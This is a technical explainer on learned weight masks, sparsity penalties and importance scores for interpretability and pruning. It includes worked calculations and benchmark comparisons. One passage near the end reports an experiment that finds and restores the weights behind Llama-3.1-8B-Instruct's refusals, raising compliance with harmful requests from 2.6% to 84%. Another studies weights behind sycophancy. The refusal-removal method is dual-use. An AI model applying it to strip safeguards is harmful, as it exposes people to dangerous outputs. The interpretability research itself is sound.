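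This example follows one full training step for a single weight. The weight is 0.8 and receives an input of 2, so it adds 1.6 to the output. The rest of the network adds 0.4, the correct output is 2, and the loss is the squared error. The keep probability is 0.9, the temperature is 1, the penalty λ is 0.1, the learning rate is 0.01, and the random number u is 0.05.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
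|---|---|---|
| Logit | log(0.9/0.1) | 2.197 |
| Noise | log(0.05/0.95) | −2.944 |
| Soft sample | σ(2.197 − 2.944) | 0.321 |
| Binary sample | 0.321 is below 0.5 | 0 |
| Loss | (0.4 − 2)² | 2.56 |
| Slope for the switch | 2 × (0.4 − 2) × 1.6 | −5.12 |
| Derivative of the soft sample | 0.321 × 0.679 | 0.218 |
| Slope of the penalty | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Slope for the logit | −5.12 × 0.218 + 0.009 | −1.11 |
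| Updated logit | 2.197 + 0.01 × 1.11 | 2.208 |

The keep probability rises from 0.900 to 0.901. If the draw had kept the weight, the output would have been correct and the slope for the switch would have been zero. Only the penalty would then have changed the logit, lowering it by 0.00009. Most steps lower this logit slightly, and an occasional removal raises it again.

The true slope of the expected loss is 0.09 × (0 − 2.56) = −0.230. The straight-through estimate averages −0.097, which has the right sign but is less than half the size. The error arises because backpropagation measures the slope of the loss at two points, 0 with the weight present and −5.12 with it removed, while the damage from removing the weight is the difference in loss between those points. At a temperature of 0.1, the average improves to about −0.21, but the standard deviation of a single estimate grows from 0.31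 to 1.3. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off for this estimator in general.

Csordás and colleagues argue that the temperature τ can be chosen freely because the rounded masks don't depend on it and the Adam optimiser cancels the factor of 1/τ in the gradient. But the derivative also contains s_i(1 − s_i), which changes with τ by different amounts for different draws, so rescaling the whole gradient can't cancel the effect. At τ = 1, a draw where l_i + ε_i is 0.3 gets about 5 times as much gradient as one where it is 3. At τ = 0.3, it gets about 4,300 times as much. Their setting of τ = 1 may well be a good one, but their argument doesn't show that the choice is harmless.

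In a network with many layers of random units, a gradient can pass through one approximation after another, and the errors can accumulate. A weight mask applies directly to the parameters, so each gradient path contains at most one such approximation. According to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), straight-through methods also tend to have low variance, and they need the loss only at masks that fully keep or fully remove each weight.

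In the example, the slope is zero when the weight is present, which is typical of trained networks. Training ends roughly where small changes to the weights no longer lower the loss, so the slopes on the training data are close to zero when no weights are removed. Much of the information about which weights matter therefore comes from draws that remove some weights.

### The hard concrete distribution

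Louizos and colleagues wanted exact zeros without the straight-through approximation. They stretch the soft sample slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clip it:

z_i = min(1, max(0, s_i(ζ − γ) + γ))

With γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, any soft sample below 1/12 becomes exactly 0 and any above 11/12 becomes exactly 1. Values in between stay fractional and give gradient descent something to follow. The probability that a weight survives has a closed form,

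P(z_i ≠ 0) = σ(l_i − τ log(−γ/ζ))

so the penalty can charge for the expected number of nonzero weights without any sampling. At a logit of 0 and a temperature of 0.5, this probability is 0.77. About 23% of draws are exactly 0, another 23% are exactly 1, and the remaining 54% are fractional. Clipped draws pass no gradient from the loss to the logit. Louizos and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because common neural network units also block gradients part of the time.

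Because the draws can be fractional, the method still optimises a softened version of the original objective. The final mask can be fractional too. Louizos and colleagues compute it by dropping the noise and applying the same stretch and clip to σ(l_i), so a weight with a logit of 1 is multiplied by 0.78.

That is harmless for making a small network, but not for explaining an existing one. Suppose a trained network computes x + y with two weights of 1. A mask of 0.5 on each weight makes it compute the average of x and y, which it never learned to do. A binary mask either keeps each weight at its trained value or removes it, so it can only produce x + y, x, y or 0. In a large network, a binary mask can also produce a new function, but it has much less freedom to do so than a fractional mask. Anyone who uses hard concrete masks on a frozen network should therefore round them at the end and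 measure the loss again.

### The whole procedure

Csordás and colleagues combine the Gumbel-sigmoid with the straight-through estimator. Their procedure for finding the weights that perform one function is as follows.

1. Train the network in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose examples that call for the function of interest, usually a subset of the original training data.
3. Give every weight a logit of about 2.2, so that its keep probability starts at 0.9.
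4. Take a batch of examples, typically 128, and divide it into four parts. For each part, draw new noise for every weight, compute the soft samples at temperature 1 and round them at 0.5.
5. Multiply the frozen weights by each mask, run that part of the batch through the masked network and compute the loss.
6. Backpropagate to the logits with the straight-through estimator, and add the slope of the sparsity penalty.
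7. Update the logits with Adam and leave the weights alone.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7. For networks that added and multiplied two-digit numbers, this took 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.
9. Keep every weight whose final keep probability is above 0.5, which means a positive logit, and remove the rest.

Dividing the batch among four random masks lets each step use all four while the network still processes each example only once. Averaging over four independent masks halves the standard deviation of the noise from the masks. Csordás and colleagues used eight masks per batch in an experiment where they trained weights and masks together, which they found harder.

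To learn a removal mask instead, in step 6 we either reverse the sign of the loss or give the damaged network a bounded target, and we penalize removed weights.

The procedure learns one logit per weight, which requires storing the logit, its gradient and the two running averages that Adam keeps. At four bytes each, these four numbers take 112 gigabytes for a model with seven billion weights, whose own weights take 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. The frozen weights need no optimiser memory, so the total is similar to that of ordinary training. Each step also draws noise for every weight, once per mask. Masking whole rows or columns removes nearly all of this extra memory and noise sampling.

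### Masks without random draws

*Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask* (Jia and Rinard, 2023) presents a method that doesn't use the noise. BinMask gives each weight a hidden real number and keeps the weight if that number is at least zero. This step function has no useful derivative either, so the backward pass treats it as the identity and applies the gradient for the switch directly to the hidden number. The hidden numbers start at 0.3 and stay between −1 and 1. The mask doesn't change during the first tenth of training, because the weights are still too unsettled to judge which ones matter.

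Training with BinMask took 3% longer than ordinary training for one image network and 11% longer for another. ProbMask, which samples several masks per step, took 1.4 and 1.9 times as long as BinMask. Jia and Rinard also found that ProbMask's accuracy dropped sharply when they fixed the mask after training, before they adjusted the weights any further. They attribute much of the drop to batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages collected during training. Those averages came from networks with randomly drawn masks, so they didn't fit the network with the fixed mask. BinMask showed no large drop because it uses the same kind of mask during training as at the end. When the weights are frozen and can't be trained further, an experimenter has to check for this drop by running the network with the final mask.

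Without the noise, each gradient describes only the current mask. On a frozen, fully trained network that starts with everything kept, the gradients from the training data are near zero, so at first the penalty determines most of each update. The consequences are worse for a removal mask, because training never tests removing two parameters that back each other up, as random draws sometimes do. The same applies to other deterministic masks, such as those that keep the k weights with the highest scores.

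Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, avoid sampling in another way, by calculating the expectation exactly. For a linear model with squared error, the expected loss over random masks equals the loss with every weight multiplied by its keep probability, plus a term for the variance of the keep-or-remove choices. A neural network isn't linear, so they run it with a second copy of the weights. A penalty that grows during training forces this copy to match the masked originals, and the exact formula applies to that penalty. Because the copied weights must change during training, the method suits compression better than the study of a fixed network. In their tests on image classifiers, another method, which replaces the count of nonzero weights with a smooth approximation, worked best.

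### Frozen weights and joint training

Louizos and colleagues, Li and Ji, and Jia and Rinard all train the weights together with the mask. This makes sense for compression, because the remaining weights can adjust to compensate for those removed.

Suppose a network outputs a + b, with both weights equal to 1, and the correct output is 2. With the weights frozen, removing b lowers the output to 1 and raises the squared error from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.1, the best keeping mask retains both weights. If the weights can change, a can grow to 2 and bring the error back to zero without b, so the best mask drops b. This second mask describes a network in which a is 2. Reading it as a description of the original network would wrongly suggest that b did nothing, when b supplied half the output.

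Only masks on frozen weights can therefore support claims such as those of Csordás and colleagues about how trained networks divide up their tasks.

A masked network can behave differently from the original even when its weights are frozen. Sazdar and colleagues learned masks over a frozen classifier and tested it on image styles absent from its training data. Removing 40% of the weights raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 85.7% to 87.8%. Their method also lowers the keep probability of weights whose gradients conflict between image styles, so a low keep probability doesn't necessarily mean that removing the weight does little damage.

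## The sparsity penalty and turning masks into a ranking

In both objectives, λ is the penalty for selecting one parameter, so the best mask selects a weight only if its averaged damage exceeds λ. At λ = 0.01, the mask selects both a weight with an averaged damage of 0.011 and one with an averaged damage of 5, so one run produces a set of weights without ranking them.

A sensible value for λ, the penalty per weight kept, depends on the size of the network. If every weight in Llama-7B were zero, the model would give all 32,000 tokens equal probability, for a loss of about 10.4. The best keeping mask can't have a higher total of loss and penalty than this, so λ times the number of weights kept can't exceed 10.4. Even a λ of one millionth therefore limits the mask to about 10 million weights, or 0.15% of the model.

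### What the penalty charges for

Louizos and colleagues used the expected L0 penalty, λ Σ p_i, where p_i is the keep probability. The objective's gradient with respect to each logit contains the factor p_i(1 − p_i), which multiplies both the damage from removing the parameter and the penalty λ, so it affects only how fast the logit moves. This factor is 0.25 at a keep probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999, so plain gradient descent is slow to reverse an early mistake once a probability has moved close to 0 or 1.

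The gradient estimator can change the penalty's effective strength. In the earlier worked training step, the straight-through estimate of the loss slope averaged less than half the true slope. The penalty's slope is exact, so for that weight λ acts as if it were about 2.4 times larger. The error varies from weight to weight, so a single λ doesn't have quite the same effective strength for all of them.

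A simpler penalty is the sum of the logits, λ Σ l_i. It pushes every logit down at the constant rate λ, whatever the probability. A weight with averaged damage D then settles where

p_i(1 − p_i) · D = λ

The left side can't exceed D/4, so a weight survives only if its damage is more than 4λ. A surviving weight's logit stops at a finite value, close to log(D/λ) when D is much larger than λ. With λ = 0.01, a damage of 1 gives a logit of 4.6 and a damage of 0.1 gives 2.1. The final logits therefore contain some ranking information that the L0 penalty would eventually erase. But the logit of a dropped weight keeps falling, and the objective has no minimum. The longer training runs, the harder it becomes for such a weight to return.

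An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the mask entries. For a binary mask, this sum is the number of weights kept, so L1 and L0 agree. They differ for fractional masks, where an entry of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the L1 penalty but 1 to the L0 penalty, which counts every nonzero entry equally. Suppose a network's output equals a single mask entry z, the correct output is 1, and the loss is (1 − z)². With a penalty coefficient of λ = 0.5, the optimum is z = 1 under L0 and z = 0.75 under L1. With λ = 1.5, it is z = 0 under L0 and z = 0.25 under L1. Louizos and colleagues note that L1 achieves sparsity by shrinking values, whereas L0 doesn't shrink the values it keeps.

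Arora and colleagues used an L1 penalty in one of the methods they tested, differentiable binary masking (DBM). Its mask entries are σ(s_i/T), where s_i is a learned score and the temperature T falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. All the entries start near 0.5, and by the end most should be near 0 or 1, where L1 and L0 differ little. If many entries end up well between 0 and 1, someone has to choose a cutoff. Barth and von Petersenn automate that choice by searching for a cutoff that meets a stated performance requirement for the model.

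### Fixing the count instead of the price

Trying different values of λ can be a poor way to reach a target size, such as 30% of the network. In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) trained an image network with the hard concrete method and varied λ over several orders of magnitude. More than 80% of the gates stayed active over most of that range, and then the share fell abruptly to below 40%.

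Their alternative minimises the loss subject to a limit ε on the expected share of active gates. A Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty strength that adjusts itself during training, enforces the limit. It starts at zero, and after each step the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (share active − ε))

where η is a learning rate. While too many gates are active, the price rises, and once the share drops below the limit, the price comes down. The extra computation is negligible. On a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, limits of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% produced active shares of 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3%. The same method handled 48 separate limits, one for each layer that had gates, which would be hopeless to tune by hand.

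The multiplier λ tends to overshoot. It grows for a long time before the network first meets the limit, then keeps removing gates until it has had time to fall. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reset λ to zero whenever the network meets the limit. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) replaces the update with a controller that responds to both the current and the accumulated violation. In its tests with a separate 30% limit for each layer, ordinary updates overshot by amounts that varied between layers, while the controller reached the targets.

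A limit also changes which weights survive. With a penalty, weights that do nothing for the task are removed. With a limit of 30%, a network that needs only 5% of its weights can keep useless ones until it reaches the limit, because the mask isn't rewarded for going further below it.

However, a limit on the number of weights removed can select mask sizes that no value of λ can. In the earlier three-weight network, removing a and b together does damage of 1, and removing c does 0.5. The best removal mask contains all three weights when λ is below 0.5 and none when it is above. With a limit of one weight, the best mask is c, and with a limit of two, it is a and b. No value of λ singles out either set (at exactly 0.5, both tie with removing everything or nothing).

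Even when some penalty strength can produce a mask of a given size, the best mask changes in jumps as the penalty strength varies. *On optimal solutions of the constrained ℓ0 regularization and its penalty problem* (2016) proves that, for the L0 problems it studies, the set of best solutions stays constant over a range of penalty strengths and then switches. These jumps probably aren't the main reason for the long plateau in the image network, since a network with thousands of gates should have many small ones. Slow training may contribute, because a small λ moves the logits so little at each step that a run can end before many gates have closed.

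### Sweeping the price to get an order

The direct way to get a ranking is to train masks at many values of λ and score each weight by the highest λ at which the mask still selects it. Ten values of λ divide the weights into at most eleven groups, and the weights within each group are tied. This takes ten training runs, or 200,000 steps if each run uses the 20,000 steps that Csordás and colleagues used for one mask.

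The sweep yields a ranking only if the sets are nested, meaning that each smaller set lies inside every larger one. As earlier examples showed, the best masks are not always nested. In the three-weight network, no ranking does the most possible damage after both one and two removals. The order c, a, b does damage of 0.5 after one removal and 0.5 after two, while the order a, b, c does 0 and then 1. Both orders average 0.5, while the best sets chosen separately for each size average 0.75.

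Arora and colleagues measured how often this happens in language models, using masks over attention heads and whole layers of neurons. They trained DBM and a second method, Node Pruning, at six to nine strengths for each of twelve combinations of model and task. Node Pruning uses hard concrete masks and holds the count near a target with Lagrange multipliers. For every pair of strengths, they calculated the share of the smaller set that also appeared in the larger one. The average was 0.97 for DBM and 0.90 for Node Pruning. The lowest task averages, 0.90 and 0.80, both came from multiple-choice questions on Llama-3.1-8B.

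Some of that overlap is expected by chance, and the measure doesn't correct for it. If the larger set contains 60% of all components, it would contain about 60% of a smaller set chosen at random. Still, the results suggest that a single ranking loses little for keeping masks over large components. They are weaker evidence about individual weights, which may have many more interchangeable backups, and about removal masks, which have to remove backups together.

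### Matryoshka Attribution

If the sets are nearly nested anyway, training can learn the ranking directly. Arora and colleagues do this with Matryoshka Attribution, named after Russian nesting dolls. It has no sparsity penalty and no random switches. Each component has a score, and every training step asks for a mask of a different, randomly chosen size:

1. Set all N scores S to zero and freeze the model.
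2. Draw a budget k uniformly from 1 to N − 1, and draw a training example.
3. Find the number c_k for which the entries of σ(S + c_k) add up to k. The sum rises steadily with c_k, so there is only one solution, and repeatedly halving an interval finds it.
4. Use α = σ(S + c_k) as the mask, run the model and compute the loss.
5. Backpropagate to the scores, update them and return to step 2.

The same scores have to work for every budget, so giving a component a high score helps only if it is worth including even when the budget is small. Raising k raises every entry of the mask, so the masks are nested.

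The slope for a score shows what replaces the price. Let g_i be the slope of the loss with respect to mask entry α_i. Then

∂L/∂S_i = α_i(1 − α_i) · (g_i − ḡ)

where ḡ is the average of all the slopes, weighted by α_j(1 − α_j). With an L0 penalty, a weight has to beat the fixed price λ. Here it has to beat the average of its competitors, and those near the current cutoff count the most. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, since c_k absorbs it.

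For example, suppose four parameters a, b, c and d contribute 2, 0, 3 and 1 to an output whose correct value is 6, and the loss is squared error. Partway through training, the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so b is ranked too high and c too low. The sampled budget is k = 2, which gives c_k = −0.5. The masked output is 2.95 and the loss is 9.30. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent updates the scores as follows.

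| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mask entry | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Slope for the mask entry | −12.2 | 0 | −18.3 | −6.1 |
| Slope for the score | −0.45 | 2.15 | −2.15 | 0.45 |
| Updated score | 2.05 | 0.78 | 0.22 | −1.05 |

The weighted average slope is −9.15. Keeping more of d would lower the loss, but by less than this average, so d's score falls. If the next two budgets were also 2, c would overtake b on the third update. With the original scores, a budget of 1 would have given mask values of 0.53, 0.29, 0.13 and 0.05, and a budget of 3 would have given 0.95, 0.87, 0.71 and 0.47.

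These masks are fractional, which can mislead training, as in the capped-sum network. Arora and colleagues tested this by running the model with the top k components fully kept and the rest fully replaced, while still computing gradients through the soft mask. On the main benchmark score, explained below, this did slightly worse than fractional masks for components (1.96 against 2.06) and slightly better for connections (6.88 against 6.59). When they also dropped the soft mask from the backward pass and sent gradients straight to the scores, two of the twelve combinations of model and task fell to the level of a random ranking.

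They also trained the reverse version, which replaces the top k components to find those whose replacement changes the answer. Its rankings did better on tests that replace the top components and worse on tests that keep them, so learning a ranking doesn't remove the difference between necessity and sufficiency.

### The benchmark results

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides the main test. It covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four kinds of task, including arithmetic and science questions. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and John gave an apple to someone, and must supply "Mary". Each example has a counterfactual partner, such as the same sentence with different names. A method ranks either the model's components or the connections between them. The evaluation keeps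 the top-ranked ones and gives the rest the values they take on the counterfactual input.

Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the counterfactual answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

so 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's preference and 1 means that it matches it. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the network and computes the area under the curve. Mueller and colleagues call this area the integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR.

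As of September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard for connections, with an average CPR of 5.6 on a secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On public test data for components, it also beat the two penalty-based methods, DBM by 0.59 and Node Pruning by 0.44. When Arora and colleagues ran a full sweep of both methods and picked a suitable run for each circuit size, the lead over each shrank to 0.21. That is still well above the variation of about 0.04 in Matryoshka Attribution's average when they retrained it with different random seeds.

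The sweeps took about 50 times as much compute as Matryoshka Attribution. Roughly a factor of six comes from longer runs, since each run in a sweep took 3,000 steps and Matryoshka Attribution took only 500. The remaining factor of eight or nine comes from needing a separate run for each penalty strength.

A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over sizes, the gap in favor of the original answer is 5.6 times as large in the circuits as in the full model, measured relative to the network with everything replaced. Circuits can widen this gap by leaving out components that work against the original answer, even though those components contribute to the model's behavior. A score of 5.6 therefore doesn't mean that the circuits reproduce the model unusually well. When Arora and colleagues trained their method to match the full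 model's output probabilities instead of widening the gap, its average CPR on a set of ten component-ranking tasks fell from 1.67 to 0.98.

CPR has no upper limit, and it gives most of its weight to large circuits. The circuit sizes are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, but the area is computed on a linear one, so half the weight goes to circuits with more than half of the network. A random ranking gets about 0.25 just because faithfulness has to reach 1 when everything is included. Arora and colleagues therefore added compactness, the share of examples on which the circuit scores the original answer above the alternative, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Compactness can't exceed 1.

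The two measures give different results for connections. The table shows averages over the twelve combinations of model and task in the validation data. EAP-IG estimates each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning applies Node Pruning to connections.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka Attribution, uniform budgets | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, budgets drawn on a log scale | 6.29 | 0.92 |
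| Edge Pruning, one strength | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 |

The gradient method has the lowest CPR and the highest compactness. Drawing small budgets more often lets Matryoshka Attribution nearly match that compactness, but slightly lowers its CPR. For someone who wants a small circuit that gets the answer right, the evidence for Matryoshka Attribution over gradient methods is therefore much weaker than the leaderboard suggests. Matryoshka Attribution still does better than a single penalised mask on both measures.

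Mueller and colleagues offer a second score for people who want to explain the whole mechanism, including the parts that hurt performance. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so faithfulness above 1 counts as an error and the best score is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) draws the same distinction between the two uses. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying harmful components. The method may add them to the circuit early because their effects are large, which lowers faithfulness.

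All these tests rank activations or connections, not single weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,057 components at the coarser level but about eight billion weights. Weights also have no natural replacement value, whereas an activation can be replaced with its value on the counterfactual input.

The method has already had trouble with finer units. When Arora and colleagues used it to rank individual neurons with the Adam optimiser's default settings, neurons that earlier work had shown to be important ranked no higher than chance. They fixed this by increasing a small constant in Adam's update rule, which made the size of each gradient matter more. When they applied the method to parameters, they scored whole rows of the weight matrices.

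## How learned masks compare with cheaper importance scores

Learning a mask takes hundreds or thousands of training steps, so it should find something that a score that takes less compute would miss. The table lists five scores for a single weight w. L is the loss, θ is all the weights, and H is the second derivative of L with respect to w, which measures how sharply the loss curves.

| Score | Formula | Assumption |
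|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | size of w, ignoring its sign | Larger weights matter more, wherever they are |
| First-order | −w · ∂L/∂w | The loss follows a straight line as w shrinks to 0 |
| Second-order | ½ · H · w² | The slope is zero and the curvature is constant |
| Integrated gradients | −w · ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂w(αθ) dα | Shrinking all the weights together gives each its fair share of the damage |
| Exact removal | L(without w) − L(intact) | All the other weights stay in place |

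The minus signs appear because removing a weight changes it by −w. Many papers drop them and use the absolute value or the square. Magnitude needs no data, so it gives a weight the same score for every task. One backward pass gives the first-order score of every weight. Integrated gradients needs a pass for each sampled value of α, and exact removal needs a separate run for each weight.

The second-order score comes from *Optimal Brain Damage*. Le Cun and colleagues left out the first-order term because the slope is zero once training reaches a minimum, and left out interactions between weights to keep the calculation manageable.

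### Where the slope misleads

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, and the log-odds of the correct answer equal a single weight w. The cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ʷ). At w = 1 the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73, and at w = 6 it gives 0.998. Removing the weight lowers the probability to 0.5 in both cases.

| Score | w = 1 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 1 | 6 |
| First-order | 0.269 | 0.015 |
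| Second-order | 0.098 | 0.044 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.691 |
| Exact removal | 0.380 | 0.691 |

Removing the larger weight does nearly twice as much damage, but its first-order score is about 18 times smaller. At w = 6 the model is so confident that the loss is almost flat, and the slope there doesn't reflect the steep stretch nearer zero. The second-order score uses the curvature at the same flat point, so it also ranks the weights in the wrong order. Integrated gradients matches exact removal because adding up the slope along the whole path gives the total change in loss.

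With more than one weight, integrated gradients and exact removal can disagree. In the capped-sum network, either of the two weights alone can keep the output at its cap. With squared error as the loss, the first-order score, the second-order score and exact removal all give both weights zero. Integrated gradients gives each weight 0.5, because it shrinks both together and the output falls below its cap once they have shrunk by more than half. The two scores add up to 1, which is the increase in loss from removing both weights.

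Arora and colleagues describe integrated gradients as an extension of Shapley values to continuous quantities. It shares a weakness with Shapley values, in that much of the path for a large network may run through versions of the network that have been shrunk too far to work.

*IGU-LoRA* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly avoids this problem because its path shrinks only the update that fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model, so the path starts from a model that already works. The method uses the scores to set how much trainable capacity each layer gets. Dividing the path into N intervals would take N + 1 gradient evaluations, so for each batch the method samples one interior point and combines it with the two ends. The ends together supply half the total weight, compared with 1/N under the usual trapezoidal rule, so the result depends much more on the local slopes at the ends than true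 integrated gradients would.

### From a gradient score to a learned ranking

Gradient scores and learned masks are more closely related than they look. Suppose a mask entry α multiplies a weight w. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to the mask entry is

∂L/∂α = w · ∂L/∂(αw)

This is the first-order score with its sign reversed, except that the gradient is computed in the masked network. For an activation, the mask blends the normal value h with a replacement h′, so the factor w becomes h − h′. The resulting score is the gradient times this difference, which interpretability researchers call attribution patching.

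Matryoshka Attribution, the method that learns a ranking from masks of random sizes, turns these slopes into updates. At the first step all N scores are zero, so a budget of k components sets every mask entry to the same value, t = k/N. If g_i(t) is the slope for entry i in that network, the earlier formula for the slope of its score becomes

∂L/∂S_i = t(1 − t) · (g_i(t) − ḡ(t))

where ḡ(t) is the average slope over all components. The first gradient is therefore a centred gradient-times-difference score, meaning one with the average subtracted.

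The budget is random, so the expected first step averages this expression over t. With a learning rate of η, plain gradient descent moves the scores from zero to

S_i = −(η/6) · (G_i − Ḡ), where G_i = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · g_i(t) dt

G_i is integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path, and Ḡ is the average of G_i over all components. The formula omits an error proportional to 1/N. Sampling budgets on a log scale changes the path weight from 6t(1 − t) to 2(1 − t), which gives more weight to networks with most components replaced.

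Arora and colleagues show that this result can fail with Adam when its updates don't depend on the size of each slope. A component's expected score then depends only on how much of the path has a slope for that component below the average slope.

### What further training adds

After the first step, the mask entries are no longer equal. Each later slope therefore measures a component's effect alongside the components that currently rank highly, whereas integrated gradients always masks all components equally.

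If the output is a × b and both weights equal 1, the output's slope with respect to a's mask entry equals b's mask entry. A uniform mask of 0.2 gives a slope of 0.2. If training later raises b's entry to 0.9 at the same budget, the slope for a rises to 0.9, and a gets credit for its joint effect with b.

On the benchmark for language-model circuits, Arora and colleagues found that their learned rankings differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly in how they ranked layers of neurons, and hardly at all in how they ranked attention heads. The stronger baselines, which included replacing one component at a time, produced rankings close to the learned ones. For large components, then, a better single-component score may provide much of the benefit of training a mask.

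The learned ranking had a clearer advantage in a test on weights. Arora and colleagues looked for the weights that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. They restored selected matrix rows to their values in the base model, from before instruction training, instead of setting weights to zero. They compared the learned ranking with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples one random point on the path per example. Both methods used the same loss, and each restored 1% of the parameters.

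| Model | Harmful compliance | Instruction following | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| Expected gradients | 59.5 | 47.5 | 76.5 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 84.0 | 71.7 | 79.5 |

Expected gradients found weights involved in refusal, but restoring them also damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Restoring the weights chosen by the learned ranking removed more of the refusals and did much less damage. In a smaller Llama model, restoring 2% of the parameters lowered the maths score from 29.5 to 10.5 when they were chosen by expected gradients, but only to 28.5 when they were chosen by the learned ranking.

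### Cheap scores on real models

The first-order score can work well in practice despite the flat-loss problem. Molchanov and colleagues measured the damage from removing individual filters in ResNet-101, an image network, and compared the resulting ranking with those produced by several scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.965 for their best first-order score and 0.587 for magnitude.

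They squared the first-order term for each batch before averaging, so positive and negative slopes could not cancel. When the average slope is zero, the average squared slope is the slope's variance, which can be large for a filter that matters to many individual batches. They also tried summing the first-order terms of all the weights in a large group before squaring, but the result correlated very poorly with real damage.

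Two experiments from October 2026 scored individual weights using gradients, with very different results. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) looked for weights that make a language model give up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

1. Collect 512 examples in which the model gave in to the user.
2. Average −w · ∂L/∂w over these examples, where L is the loss on the answer that the model gave. A high score predicts that removing the weight will make that answer less likely.
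3. Average the absolute value of the same quantity over 512 neutral questions and ordinary instructions, and protect the top 0.005% of weights in each matrix.
4. Rank the remaining weights within each matrix, take the 1,000 with the highest ranks across the model and set them all to zero.

The share of questions on which the model gave in fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar sizes from the same matrices left the rates at 57.4% and 50.8%, so size and location alone don't explain the effect. The rate also fell on a dataset not used in the selection.

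Removing the selected weights also made both models less responsive to correct information from reliable sources, so these weights do more than support sycophancy. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were also in the sycophancy selection. A selection based on factual recall overlapped with it by about 1%. Repeating the sycophancy selection with fresh examples gave overlaps of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen.

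The slope was probably informative here because training flattens the average loss on the training data, and not the loss on a chosen set of bad answers. But the method scores each weight separately in the intact model and then removes 1,000 at once. Shapira and colleagues write out what this omits. If A is the set of removed weights and H_ij measures how the slope for weight i changes with weight j, the next term in the predicted damage is

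½ · Σ w_i · w_j · H_ij, summed over all i and j in A

The second-order term in the expansion of the loss includes the joint effects of pairs of weights, which single-weight scores miss. This term can be large even when few weights are removed, because the loss may curve sharply in those directions. The researchers therefore used the scores only to choose 1,000 weights, then measured the effect by removing them. This showed that those weights matter, but a learned mask might have found a set of the same size with a larger or more specific effect.

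Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, used gradients to choose which weights to train. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A. B starts at zero, so the estimated effect of removing a weight, −w · ∂L/∂w, is zero for every weight in B. They used the size of the gradient alone, which measures how quickly the loss responds to a change in a weight, not the effect of removing it.

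They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-3B on five tasks in a row, training only 10% of the entries of B. One version trained the entries with the largest gradients (the gradient mask), and the other trained a random selection of the same size (the random mask). By the end, the average loss on the first four tasks had risen by 0.449 with the gradient mask and by 0.294 with the random mask. The random mask did better in all seven repetitions, and in all four on a second model, Phi-2. Medical questions accounted for about 80% of the difference on Qwen. The accuracy results were inconclusive, with a 95% interval from 2.9 percentage points in favour of the random mask to 4.8 in favour of the gradient mask.

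The gradient mask fit each new task better at first. It seems to have found weights that change the loss quickly, which may be the wrong ones to train if the aim is to preserve earlier learning. This supports using a random control of the same density, though it isn't evidence against gradient scores for removal. The control also has to draw from the same weights as the gradient mask, which never selects from A because the gradient for A is zero while B is zero. When Sun and colleagues let the random mask draw from both matrices, the two methods looked about equal, at 0.437 and 0.428.

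Exact removal can show when an individual weight matters, which none of these scores does. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used it this way on four small language models. For each sampled weight, they ran the model with and without it and recorded how much the next-token probabilities changed at each position. They then gave the most affected passages to a large language model, which generated up to 100 short conditions in Python. One condition for a weight in a model of Python code was that the current token is "import" or "from".

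To test a condition, they kept the weight only where the condition held and removed it everywhere else. This had to recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere. Keeping the weight only where the condition failed had to recover no more than 25%. They also rejected any condition that held at more than half of all positions, because such a broad condition would pass the first test while describing almost nothing.

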